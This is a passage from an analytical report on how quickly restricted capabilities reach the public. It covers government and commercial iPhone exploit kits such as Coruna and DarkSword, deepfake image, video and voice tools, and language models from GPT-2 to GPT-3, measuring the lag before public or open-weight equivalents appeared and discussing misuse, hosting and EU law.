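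The two studies looked at different flaws. Browsers and phone systems attract many researchers, partly because the makers pay for reports, and researchers who search the same new code with similar tools will often find the same mistake at about the same time. The flaws RAND studied came from a company whose business depended on keeping them secret. It had good reason to prefer obscure flaws, because an easily found one would soon have been useless to it.

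The two studies also counted different events. RAND counted a rediscovery when a secret flaw became public. Herr and colleagues counted one when a second person reported the same flaw to its maker, which could happen long before the public heard of it. Their method is limited because duplicate reports largely stop once the maker fixes the flaw, which may be why Android's rate rose so little after the first three months, to just over 21 percent at 120 days. A secret exploit can remain open to rediscovery for years, but neither dataset follows flaws in popular software for that long.

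The choice of rate matters a great deal over several years. Suppose an agency keeps one exploit for five years and the chance of rediscovery is the same every year. The chance that someone else finds the flaw in that time is about 25 percent at RAND's rate of 5.7 percent a year, and between 56 and 67 percent at 15 to 20 percent a year. The higher figures probably overstate the risk for a well-chosen flaw, since the duplicate reports in the Herr study cluster in the first months.

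Neither study measures how often a rival agency finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret, which is what worries critics of stockpiling most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's figures and adds that the dataset is small and may be unusual. In 2016, for example, the Chinese group Buckeye was already using tools like the NSA's, but no one had publicly disclosed the flaw, so by RAND's measure it was still undiscovered. The Herr study would also have missed the case, because Buckeye did not report the flaw to Microsoft.

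Brown, of the exploit company Exodus, also disagreed with RAND's numbers. He told Motherboard that the average shelf life was closer to one year, with a maximum of three, and that patches and disclosures had become much more common in the previous five years or so (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). This was one seller's impression, but a collection of exploits spanning many years would be slow to reflect such a change. Both studies also predate the AI models that find software flaws, and those models may have made rediscovery even faster.

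### Spyware exploits in the hands of Russian spies

In 2023, state hackers who were not known to be customers of commercial spyware companies began using those companies' exploits. In August 2024 Google's Threat Analysis Group described attacks on visitors to Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024. It attributed them, with moderate confidence, to APT29, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

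By November 2023, the Russian hackers were using an iPhone exploit that closely matched one Intellexa, the maker of the Predator spyware, had used that September. By July 2024, they were using an exploit for Chrome on Android phones that closely matched one NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, had used that May. The gap was about two months in each case. Apple and Google had already patched the flaws, so the attacks worked only on phones whose owners had not updated them. Google did not know whether the hackers had bought, stolen or copied the exploits.

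These lags measure how long one government took to acquire exploits that other governments could buy. Neither exploit became publicly available, and two months is how long a well-resourced adversary took.

### Coruna

In 2025 a whole kit spread the same way and then reached criminals too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), published on 3 March, describes 23 exploits arranged in five full chains, which together could break into iPhones running iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. In the summer a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on hacked Ukrainian websites and delivered it only to selected visitors. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone,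 wherever the owner was. Help Net Security's *Coruna* dates the Ukrainian attacks to July and the criminal ones to December, so each step took five months.

The criminals replaced the spying program with one that searched the phone for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. Some of its code comments looked as if a language model had written them. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that criminals used Coruna to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices.

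Coruna's history goes back further than February 2025. The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) compared the kit's code with that of Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign it exposed in June 2023 that had infected the iPhones of dozens of its own employees. It concluded that Coruna was an updated version of the same framework. One of Coruna's five exploits that attack the core of the operating system was a revised version of the one used in Triangulation, and the developers wrote two others after Kaspersky exposed the campaign. Exposure and patching ended the usefulness of particular exploits but did not stop the developers from writing more.

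How the kit got out is only partly known. In March, Google said the route was unclear, though it suspected an active market in second-hand exploits. Smalley links Coruna to Peter Williams, a former executive of Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for the defence contractor L3Harris. According to CyberScoop, Williams admitted stealing at least eight exploits or components meant only for the US government and its allies and selling them to a Russian broker for millions of dollars. A US court sentenced him to about seven years in prison in February 2026. The US Treasury says the broker, Operation Zero, resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026). If Coruna came from this theft, an insider at the supplier leaked it rather than an approved customer.

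Apple patched the newest browser flaw in the Coruna kit on 22 January 2024, nearly two years before the criminal campaign. The kit was already out of date when Google first saw it, but the criminals still made money from it.

### DarkSword

DarkSword spread faster and worked on newer phones. It chains six flaws and could take over iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7 when the owner opened a web page. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traces its users by month:

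- In early November 2025 a group that Google could not identify used it on people in Saudi Arabia, through a fake Snapchat page.
- Later that month it appeared in Turkey in attacks that Google connected to PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company. A different PARS customer used it in Malaysia in January 2026.
- From December 2025 at the latest, the Russian group that had used Coruna was delivering DarkSword through Ukrainian websites.

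The Russian copy looks second-hand. It did not support iOS 18.7, although a month earlier other users already had a version that did, and a Russian comment in its code suggests that the operators weren't sure whether one step was necessary.

Google published its findings on 18 March 2026. Within days, somebody posted a version of DarkSword on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool*. Jungco's *New ‘DarkSword’ Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack* (2026) had reported the leak by 24 March. The leak came about four and a half months after DarkSword's first known use. The real lag is longer, because Google found signs that the developers had written part of the kit months before the Saudi attacks.

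Apple had fixed all six flaws by the time of the leak, the last in iOS 26.3. But up to a quarter of all iPhones were still running iOS 18, some because their owners disliked the new version's look or its AI features. Antipov (2026) reported on 4 August, in *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп*, that seven or eight independent groups were using the leaked code.

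| Exploit or kit | Earliest known restricted use | Maker's patch | In public or criminal hands | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team's Flash exploit | Unknown | 8 July 2015 | 5 July 2015 | Unknown |
| EternalBlue | About 2012 | 14 March 2017 | 14 April 2017 | Five years or more |
| Coruna | June 2023 or earlier, as Triangulation | January 2024, for the newest browser flaw | December 2025 | At least two and a half years |
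| DarkSword | November 2025 or earlier | By iOS 26.3, early 2026 | March 2026 | At least four and a half months |

The Coruna entry measures the lag until criminals had the kit, because the fake websites show that a gang had it but not that an ordinary person could have bought it. The lag would be longer under a strict definition of a public copy. The table also omits exploits that never left a government's possession, so it can't give the odds that a restricted exploit will leak.

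By autumn, criminals were running the kits as a business. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation that bought online advertisements and attacked the iPhones of people who tapped on them. Between 12 May and 17 November, Roshan and Stein linked the operation to more than 480 advertising domains and found targets in over 47 countries. The software checked each phone's iOS version and chose among four kits, and the operators recorded which sales channel had brought in the victim of each wallet theft.

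The security company iVerify, whose report Smalley summarises, found 1.07 spyware infections per thousand scans of consumers' phones. About 75 percent of its detections involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword, and the rest involved commercial spyware such as Pegasus. In December 2024, before Coruna and DarkSword were circulating among criminals, iVerify had found 2.5 Pegasus infections per thousand scans. The fall does not show that Pegasus became rarer, because many of the people who requested the earlier scans had reason to think a government was targeting them, and the number of ordinary users has since quadrupled. People still choose to be scanned, so even the new figure may be too high for the general population.

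### What the public still lacks

Smalley reports iVerify's view that Coruna and DarkSword give an attacker as much control over a phone as Pegasus does. That may be true once an attack has succeeded, but the tools differ in which phones they work on and how they get in. NSO's best-known exploits are "zero-click", meaning that the owner doesn't have to open anything. CERT-FR (2025), the French government's computer emergency team, notes that such attacks leave few traces and that there is no good way to detect them. DarkSword needs the owner to visit a page, and Apple had fixed every flaw it used by the time the public could download it. It becomes less useful as more phones update, whereas a government that pays for Pegasus expects new exploits to replace those that stop working.

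The leaked kits did not overcome every defence. Coruna stopped running if it found that the owner had turned on Lockdown Mode, an iPhone setting that disables many features to improve protection. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told CyberScoop in March that no one had yet seen spyware infect an iPhone in that mode.

Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab first documented Pegasus on an activist's iPhone in August 2016, which gives a firm starting date, though NSO had customers earlier. If the parity test is taking over an out-of-date iPhone when its owner opens a web page, the public copy arrived with the DarkSword leak in March 2026, a lag of about nine years and seven months. If the test is taking over a fully updated iPhone without any action by the owner, and continuing to do so after each patch, the case is censored, because governments still have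 a capability that the public lacks. That lag is more than ten years so far. In November 2026 TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026) described a new round of warnings from Apple to people targeted by such spyware.

Some sellers claim their products close the gap. *"ZeroDayRAT" Spyware Targets Android and iOS* (ThaiCERT, 2026) describes a program advertised on the messaging service Telegram in February. Its sellers claim it gives full remote control of phones running Android 5 to 16 and iOS up to version 26. The expensive part of a spyware service is getting the program onto an updated phone without the owner's help, and a control panel is cheap by comparison.

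The files behind the advertising operation are a more serious sign. Roshan and Stein found that one of its four kits, GhostWave, was meant for iOS 18 phones already patched against DarkSword. The kit also referred to an exploit for iOS 26.3, the version that fixed the last of DarkSword's flaws. They did not recover that exploit, so whether it worked is unknown. If it did, criminals have also begun to get replacements for patched exploits, and a supply of those replacements is most of what governments have been paying for.

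## Deepfake tools for images, video and voices

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of a real person doing or saying something they never did. The same software dubs films and gives a voice back to people who have lost theirs to illness. A patch can't disable a deepfake program the way it can a phone exploit, so a copy downloaded in 2022 still works today. Universities and companies held back some of the best early tools, but the public usually had something similar within a year, and sometimes had it already.

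### Faces

In March 2016 a group of German and American researchers demonstrated Face2Face, a program that almost instantly transferred an actor's facial expressions from an ordinary webcam to a politician in a YouTube clip. It fitted a three-dimensional model of a face to every frame of both videos, copied the expression from one model to the other, and redrew the politician's face. The researchers published the method but did not release the program. They had no approved customers either, so Face2Face was more an unreleased prototype than a restricted release.

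In December 2017 Motherboard reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos, using a home computer and free machine-learning software. The code soon circulated, and in January 2018 another user packaged the method as FakeApp, which required no programming. Reddit banned the deepfakes forum on 7 February, when it had about 90,000 members. The code appeared about 21 months after Face2Face, and the app about 22 months after.

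However, the Reddit code took hours of processing to replace one person's face with another's, while Face2Face controlled an existing face live. If a public equivalent must also control someone else's face live, it is probably Avatarify, a free program released in April 2020 that let people join video calls as someone else. That makes the lag just over four years. Avatarify animated a still photo and its results looked cruder, so a stricter test would put the date later.

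DeepNude was an app that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes. Its developer withdrew it in June 2019, within days of its launch, after press coverage. In 2023 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, reported that GitHub had been hosting copies of the code, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

### Pictures from a written description

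Face-swap programs could only alter existing pictures. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced on 6 April 2022, could produce a realistic picture of almost anything from a sentence. It is a diffusion model, trained to remove random noise that the developer has added to millions of captioned pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a picture that fits the user's description remains.

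OpenAI let people in gradually from a waiting list. According to Kamachee and colleagues, its other precautions included removing sexual images from the training data, blocking requests for explicit content or for celebrities by name, and suspending suspicious users. Midjourney, a rival closed service, opened to anyone on 12 July. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August, 138 days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI dropped its waiting list on 28 September. By then, owners of good gaming computers had been able to run Stable Diffusion at home for five weeks.

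Stable Diffusion's pictures had half the width and height of DALL-E 2's and followed descriptions less faithfully, so a graphic designer might not have accepted it as an equal. But it was ahead at depicting real people from the day it was released, because OpenAI tried to prevent DALL-E 2 from depicting celebrities, while Stability AI could do little to enforce its rules against misuse once people were running the model on their own machines. DALL-E 2 was therefore never the restricted original for that ability, since OpenAI did not intend to offer it to anyone.

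Early misuse of Stable Diffusion mostly involved celebrities, whose faces were already in its training data. In August 2022 Google researchers described DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image generator to draw a particular person or object from a handful of photos. They had developed it on Google's own Imagen, which the company was withholding from the public, but outside programmers had it working on Stable Diffusion in September. From then on, Kamachee and colleagues write, anyone with a few photos online could be a target.

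Google announced Imagen on 23 May 2022 without releasing its code or a public demonstration. Google said it withheld them because people could misuse the model and because part of the training data came from web collections containing pornography and racist material. A laboratory backed by Stability AI released the nearest open equivalent, DeepFloyd IF, on 28 April 2023, closely following the design in Google's paper.

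Imagen and DeepFloyd IF were scored on the same measure, which is rare among deepfake tools. Researchers often score image generators by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photos; lower is better. On the same collection of captioned photos, DALL-E 2 scored 10.39, Imagen 7.27 and the largest version of DeepFloyd IF 6.66. By that measure, the lag between Imagen and DeepFloyd IF was 340 days. The score doesn't measure whether a generated person looks like the real one, and most people who wanted fake pictures had no reason to wait for DeepFloyd IF, because Stable Diffusion had already been available for eight months.

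### Video

OpenAI previewed its video generator, Sora, on 15 February 2024 and gave access to safety testers and a small number of artists and film-makers. A rival, Dream Machine from the American company Luma AI, opened to everyone on 12 June, about four months later. In November some of the artists with early access to Sora put up a web page that let anyone use Sora, in protest at how OpenAI was treating them. OpenAI shut off access after about three hours.

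The Chinese company Tencent published the weights of its HunyuanVideo model on 3 December 2024, 292 days after OpenAI previewed Sora. OpenAI opened Sora to paying customers six days later. Alibaba's Wan 2.1 followed in February 2025, about a year after the Sora preview, and its smallest version could run on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

Whether these models equalled Sora depends on the test. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) scored generated videos of robots on both how well the robot did its task and how the video looked. The original Sora got 0.323 overall, HunyuanVideo 0.479 and the large version of Wan 2.1 0.497. Even CogVideoX-5B, an open-weight model from August 2024, got 0.385. On this test the lag was only about six months. But a model's score on robot videos is a poor guide to how well it generates human faces, and the Sora that customers could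 use may have differed from the version OpenAI had previewed.

By the time open-weight models matched Sora, the best closed models had improved further. *VideoVerse* (2025) compared open-weight generators with Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 and found the open ones considerably behind on every dimension it measured. Alibaba, which had released some of the strongest open-weight models, did not release the weights of Wan 2.5 or Wan 2.6. In May 2026, *WorldReasonBench* (2026), which tests whether generators can predict what happens next in a scene, still found a clear gap between closed and open models. The uncertainty ranges of the best open model and the weakest closed one overlapped only in logical reasoning. In June, no open-weight model ranked in the top five of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*.

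The gap then closed quickly. On 3 August the Chinese company MiniMax published the weights of its H3 model, according to 第一财经's *通用视频模型MiniMax H3正式开源* (2026). The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model* reports that H3 became the first open-weight model to lead a video ranking, placing first for editing, second for video from text and third for video from a picture.

Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* also gives scores for silent clips made from a picture, from blind votes between pairs of videos. It uses the Elo system from chess, in which a model with a lead of d points should win a share

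1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its comparisons. In August 2026 Google's Gemini Omni Flash had 1365 points, H3 had 1346, and the next open-weight model, from the Cosmos3 family, had 1263. Voters should therefore prefer Gemini to the Cosmos3 model about 64 percent of the time, but to H3 only about 53 percent of the time. Gemini Omni Flash was the only closed model above H3, and *Sci-VBench* (2026) dates it to June. On this measure the backward-looking gap in August was about two months.

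A Chinese ranking from October shows how safeguards complicate such comparisons. H3 scored 71.46, ahead of an updated Gemini Omni Flash at 67.38 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 at 64.63, according to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026). Both rivals had limits that affected some tasks, such as content checks, length caps and restrictions on showing real people, and the ranking counted every blocked clip as zero. H3 may therefore have led partly because it attempted tasks that the others refused. This scoring is an unfair measure of picture quality, but it is close to the right test of how useful a model is for making deepfakes.

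MiniMax withheld the part of H3 that produces the highest resolution and the part that turns a user's request into detailed instructions. H3 also has 33 billion parameters, which take up about 66 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. No gaming card has that much memory, though compressed versions need less. Anyone may download this near-equal of the best closed video model, but many people could only use it through a rented computer or a website that runs it for them.

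### Voices

Adobe demonstrated VoCo on 3 November 2016. Given about 20 minutes of a person's recorded speech, it let a user type new words into the transcript and hear them in that person's voice. Adobe never sold it. In September 2017 Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, let people clone their own voices, but the results sounded robotic. In June 2019 a master's student at the University of Liège published code that could imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio, rebuilding a method that Google researchers had described the year before. Public code for roughly imitating a stranger's voice therefore arrived two years and seven months after VoCo's demonstration. The demonstration sounded better, and probably no free tool equalled it until some years later.

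Later lags were much shorter. On 5 January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, which could imitate a voice from a three-second recording, but withheld the model because of the risk of impersonation. The start-up ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning service to the public 18 days later, on 23 January. Its system needed a longer recording, but worked well enough that the company was publicly complaining about misuse within a week. By September the German company Coqui had published the weights of XTTS, which could clone a voice from about six seconds of speech. In June 2024 Microsoft described VALL-E 2, whose output it judged as natural as human speech on two standard tests, and said it had no plans to release that model either.

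OpenAI's Voice Engine is the clearest case of a company restricting something the public already had. OpenAI announced it on 29 March 2024 and said it could copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech. Only a few partners could use it, including an education company and a hospital-based institute helping patients who had lost their speech. By then, ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning for 14 months, and XTTS had been free to download for six. But OpenAI had first developed Voice Engine in late 2022, a few weeks or months before ElevenLabs launched its public service. Outsiders learned this only because OpenAI mentioned the date.

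Voice Engine was still in limited preview a year after the announcement. By late 2025 OpenAI was offering custom voices to approved business customers, who had to supply a recording of the speaker's consent. The restriction kept fraudsters from using OpenAI's product but did little to stop them from cloning voices with other tools. In January 2024, two months before the announcement, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake President Biden voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording said it had taken less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

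The next tool to be withdrawn was Microsoft's own speech generator, VibeVoice. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company published it on 25 August 2025, and it could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. On 5 September Microsoft announced that people had used it in ways that did not fit its stated purpose. Microsoft (2025) first wrote that the project would stay disabled until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible", but later changed the wording to say that it had removed the code.

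The model had been available for about ten days. Users had a backup online by 4 September, and the licence allowed anyone to copy and redistribute the software. Microsoft also left up the smaller of its two voice-cloning models, which was still on Hugging Face in 2026 with 35,100 downloads, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice*. A replacement released in December 2025 offers a fixed set of voices in a form meant to make cloning harder, and people who want another voice have to ask Microsoft. That model had 649,000 downloads, so most users may not need cloning.

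The table gives the dates for images, video and voices. The date beside each original is when it was first announced, and the lags are measured from that date.

| Original | First public product | First open code or weights |
|---|---|---|
| Face2Face (March 2016) | FakeApp, January 2018: 22 months | Reddit face-swap code, December 2017: 21 months |
| VoCo (November 2016) | Lyrebird, September 2017: 10 months | Liège student's code, June 2019: 2 years 7 months |
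| DALL-E 2 (April 2022) | Midjourney, July 2022: 3 months | Stable Diffusion, August 2022: 4.5 months |
| Imagen (May 2022) | Midjourney, July 2022: under 2 months | DeepFloyd IF, April 2023: 11 months |
| VALL-E (January 2023) | ElevenLabs, January 2023: 18 days | XTTS, September 2023: 8 months |
| Sora (February 2024) | Dream Machine, June 2024: 4 months | HunyuanVideo, December 2024: 9.5 months |
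| Voice Engine (March 2024) | ElevenLabs, 14 months earlier | XTTS, 6 months earlier |

Most rows apply a loose standard, counting a public tool as equivalent if it did the same kind of job with realistic results. Only the Imagen row depends on a score that both models share, and requiring equal quality would lengthen the wait in several of the others. For the five restricted tools from 2022 onwards, a paid or free service always came before open weights. The service took a few months at most to appear, and open weights, which people can use without a company watching, took up to eleven months.

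### What people did with the public tools

The best count of deepfake tools in circulation comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied model variants, which are image generators that somebody has trained further for a particular purpose, such as drawing one person. They collected every variant tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, and found 34,439 by December 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. The first appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened and three months after Stable Diffusion's release. Users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone.

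Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open-weight image generator. Hawkins and colleagues checked this by reading the names and descriptions of a separate sample of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants from Civitai and Hugging Face. Identifiable people were the subject of 7.3 percent of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29 percent of the Flux ones. Of the 2,083 deepfake variants in this sample, 96 percent depicted women.

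Some of the women were not conventionally famous. More than 1,000 of the celebrity variants had tags linking the subject to Instagram, and one subject had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Making a variant took as few as 20 photos and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Only 2,804 accounts uploaded the whole collection, and one of them uploaded 975 variants. The uploaders do not seem to have done it for the money, since the tips they received on the site totaled roughly $1,500.

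These figures measure how many tools were available, not how many fake images people made or how many victims there were. The team deliberately generated no images. One download may lead to no pictures or to thousands, and the team could not see private groups. Not every variant is sexual. About 14.5 percent of the celebrity variants were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2 percent "nude", though Civitai's ban on sexual images of real people gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags.

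Evidence of harm comes mostly from hotlines and investigators. Kamachee and colleagues collect several series:

- Reports involving generative AI to the American hotline for child sexual exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. These include text, such as advice on grooming, as well as images.
- The research company Graphika counted 34 providers of fake nude images whose websites drew over 24 million visitors in September 2023.
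- The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported a 26,362 percent rise in realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse between 2024 and 2025.

The last percentage is so large because the charity found only 13 such videos in 2024, compared with 3,440 in 2025. The rise is still alarming, and it came in the first full year after capable open-weight video models appeared. Better detection and more reporting probably explain part of all three trends, and none has a comparison group to show what would have happened without the public models.

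Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make fake intimate images of real people on a large scale, although some researchers got around parts of its protection. Communities devoted to such images formed around Stable Diffusion within months. The two tools appeared in the same year and did much the same job, differing mainly in their safeguards and in who controlled the model.

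### How much depends on the developer

A developer that publishes weights can still remove sexual images from the training data, so that the model never learns to produce them. Stability AI trained its first Stable Diffusion models on barely filtered web images, filtered out adult content for version 2.0 in November 2022, and appears to have returned to less filtered data for SDXL in July 2023. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 sexually explicit variants of the first generation, 186 of version 2 and 19,015 of SDXL. They conclude that filtering strongly reduces misuse, but acknowledge that other changes to the models may have contributed to the differences.

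The numbers support a weaker claim. The same analysis gives the ratio of explicit variants to ordinary ones as 0.49 for the first generation and 0.20 for version 2, which implies roughly 76,000 ordinary variants for the first and 930 for the second. Explicit variants fell by 99.5 percent, but ordinary ones fell by almost 99 percent too, so users abandoned version 2 for nearly all purposes. The filter may have been one reason they left, and the lower ratio suggests that it had some effect on those who stayed. But users could leave only because the older model could still be downloaded, and a filter on the next release can't change that.

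The pattern is similar for open-weight video models. Kamachee and colleagues found that Wan models made about 94 percent of the explicit clips that they could attribute to a model on Civitai, and 91 percent of the ordinary clips, so Wan's share of the explicit material there mostly reflects its popularity. But on the Reddit forums in the same study, Wan received 40 percent of the mentions in explicit forums and only 16 percent in ordinary ones.

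Keeping a model's weights private does not guarantee that it won't be misused. In late December 2025, users of Grok, the closed AI system of Elon Musk's company xAI, used its image-editing feature to undress people in photos. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour at the peak. xAI could change the feature afterwards, but while it worked, the abuse required no technical skill.

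### Hosting sites, payment and law

Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that control has failed for good once a public copy exists. Most people who misuse these tools do not train models themselves. They depend on a website that hosts the model variant, an app that runs it, a search engine or app store that leads them there, and a company that processes the payment. Each of these can make the tool harder to reach, even though the weights remain on thousands of hard drives.

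In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws, Civitai banned all models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media called this a major blow to the makers of deepfake pornography. Those makers then organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules also forbade the models, but the company took nearly five months to remove some of them.

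It is unclear whether the ban worked. Five thousand is about a seventh of the 34,439 variants that Hawkins and colleagues had counted five months earlier. If no other site took in the rest, most of the collection is no longer easily available to the public. That is doubtful, because a separate website also archives what Civitai deletes. The episode does suggest that payment companies could do in a few weeks what Civitai's own rules had not done in two and a half years.

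Hawkins and colleagues found another sign that enforcement matters. Civitai strictly prohibited realistic depictions of minors, blocked attempts to upload such models and removed others every month. The team found no such models in its sample, although the site openly offered tens of thousands of models of adult celebrities. The true number may not be zero, because people who upload forbidden material have the most reason to hide it from researchers. Still, a site that hosts models can apparently enforce a rule when it wants to.

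Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material and those that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban is part of an amendment that the EU published on 24 July (ComplexDiscovery, *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*, 2026).

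The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service and using it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban applies to general image tools as well as dedicated "nudify" apps. Providers may put a system on the EU market only if it has adequate technical safeguards against producing such material, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). App stores that keep offering the services also face penalties (Euronews, 2026).

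Companies with European customers and a bank account have strong reasons to obey the law, as do Apple and Google, which own the main app stores. The law can barely reach a person who downloaded an open-weight model in 2023 and uses it at home. The AI Act generally places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, though national criminal laws may apply to them. The law's effect is harder to predict for anonymous operators outside the EU and for sites that host model variants without running them. Soares reported in June, in *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, that the enforcement procedures were still unsettled.

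The ban has been in force for three days, so its effect is still unknown. Visits to nudify websites from Europe would be a good early measure, since Graphika has already shown that such traffic can be counted. If visits fall while downloads of open-weight models stay the same, the law will have reduced use of the public copies without removing them from circulation.

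## Language models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-R1

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next word. By predicting one word after another, it can write articles, letters or code, and a model that drafts a charity's newsletter can also draft spam. The strongest models cost millions of dollars to train, so most people can run one themselves only if its developer publishes the weights or the weights leak.

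### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could write a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, and compared the problem to deepfakes, so it published only a version with 124 million parameters. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks.

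OpenAI then released larger versions in stages: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million on 20 August and the full model on 5 November. The pauses gave it time to study risks and benefits as the models grew, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Research partners, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had the full model before its public release. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet published a model of the full size. Some developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI, were also holding back their largest versions.

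Later that month, two master's students at Brown University put the weights of a model the same size as OpenAI's online, about six months after OpenAI announced its model and more than two months before OpenAI released it. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes the training. The students had never worked on language models. OpenAI had not released its training text, so they assembled a substitute from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They adapted the training code from Grover, the Allen Institute's model, and estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000 at commercial prices.

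The Brown researchers who replicated GPT-2 concluded that an overwhelming number of people could do the same. That was slightly overstated, since Google donated their computing, two Brown faculty members were co-authors, and they could build on Grover's working code. Still, a cost of $50,000 would not have stopped a government or a large criminal gang.

To test whether their model matched GPT-2, the students compared the two on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, and the scores were about the same on most datasets. Claims to have matched GPT-2 need checking, because the maker of an earlier replica admitted in *Addendum* that it was not identical to OpenAI's model, that test text had got into the training text, and that the published samples did not come from the final version.

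A test on human readers gives almost the same lag. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's articles out of 10. OpenAI reported in November that the full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. By this measure, the 774-million version was already close to the full model when OpenAI released it in August, 187 days after announcing GPT-2.

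OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that they had done so. The Middlebury researchers had adapted the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, which showed that extremists could do the same. The lack of observed misuse does not prove that GPT-2 was harmless, because the two versions closest to full strength had been public for less than three months and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat.

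Researchers also didn't find a reliable way to detect machine-written text during the nine months. In August OpenAI thought a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. The one it released in November caught about 95 percent of the full model's output. If a detector also mistook 5 percent of human writing for machine output, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts.

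Replication has since become far cheaper. Willison (2024) described code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20. Gokaslan explained in Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) that the students' collection of web pages became a standard dataset for researchers because OpenAI never released its own.

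### GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the model. From June 2020, approved applicants could send text to the model on OpenAI's computers, and in November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list. It later began selling access to GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1-preview on the day it announced each one.

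The public could therefore use all three models, the last two immediately. The lags below count the time until somebody could run an equal model without the developer's involvement. Until then, OpenAI kept its usual controls over users and could withdraw a model, as it did with the original GPT-3 models in January 2024.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, is the fullest account of how others caught up with GPT-3. It examines nine models and counts a model as a replica if it had the same design as the original and scored within 2 percent of it on the same tests.

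By December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, Google's sister company DeepMind had a better model called Gopher. But it did not describe Gopher publicly for another year and never released the weights. The first successful replica of GPT-3 was OPT-175B, which Meta announced in May 2022, 23 months after the original.

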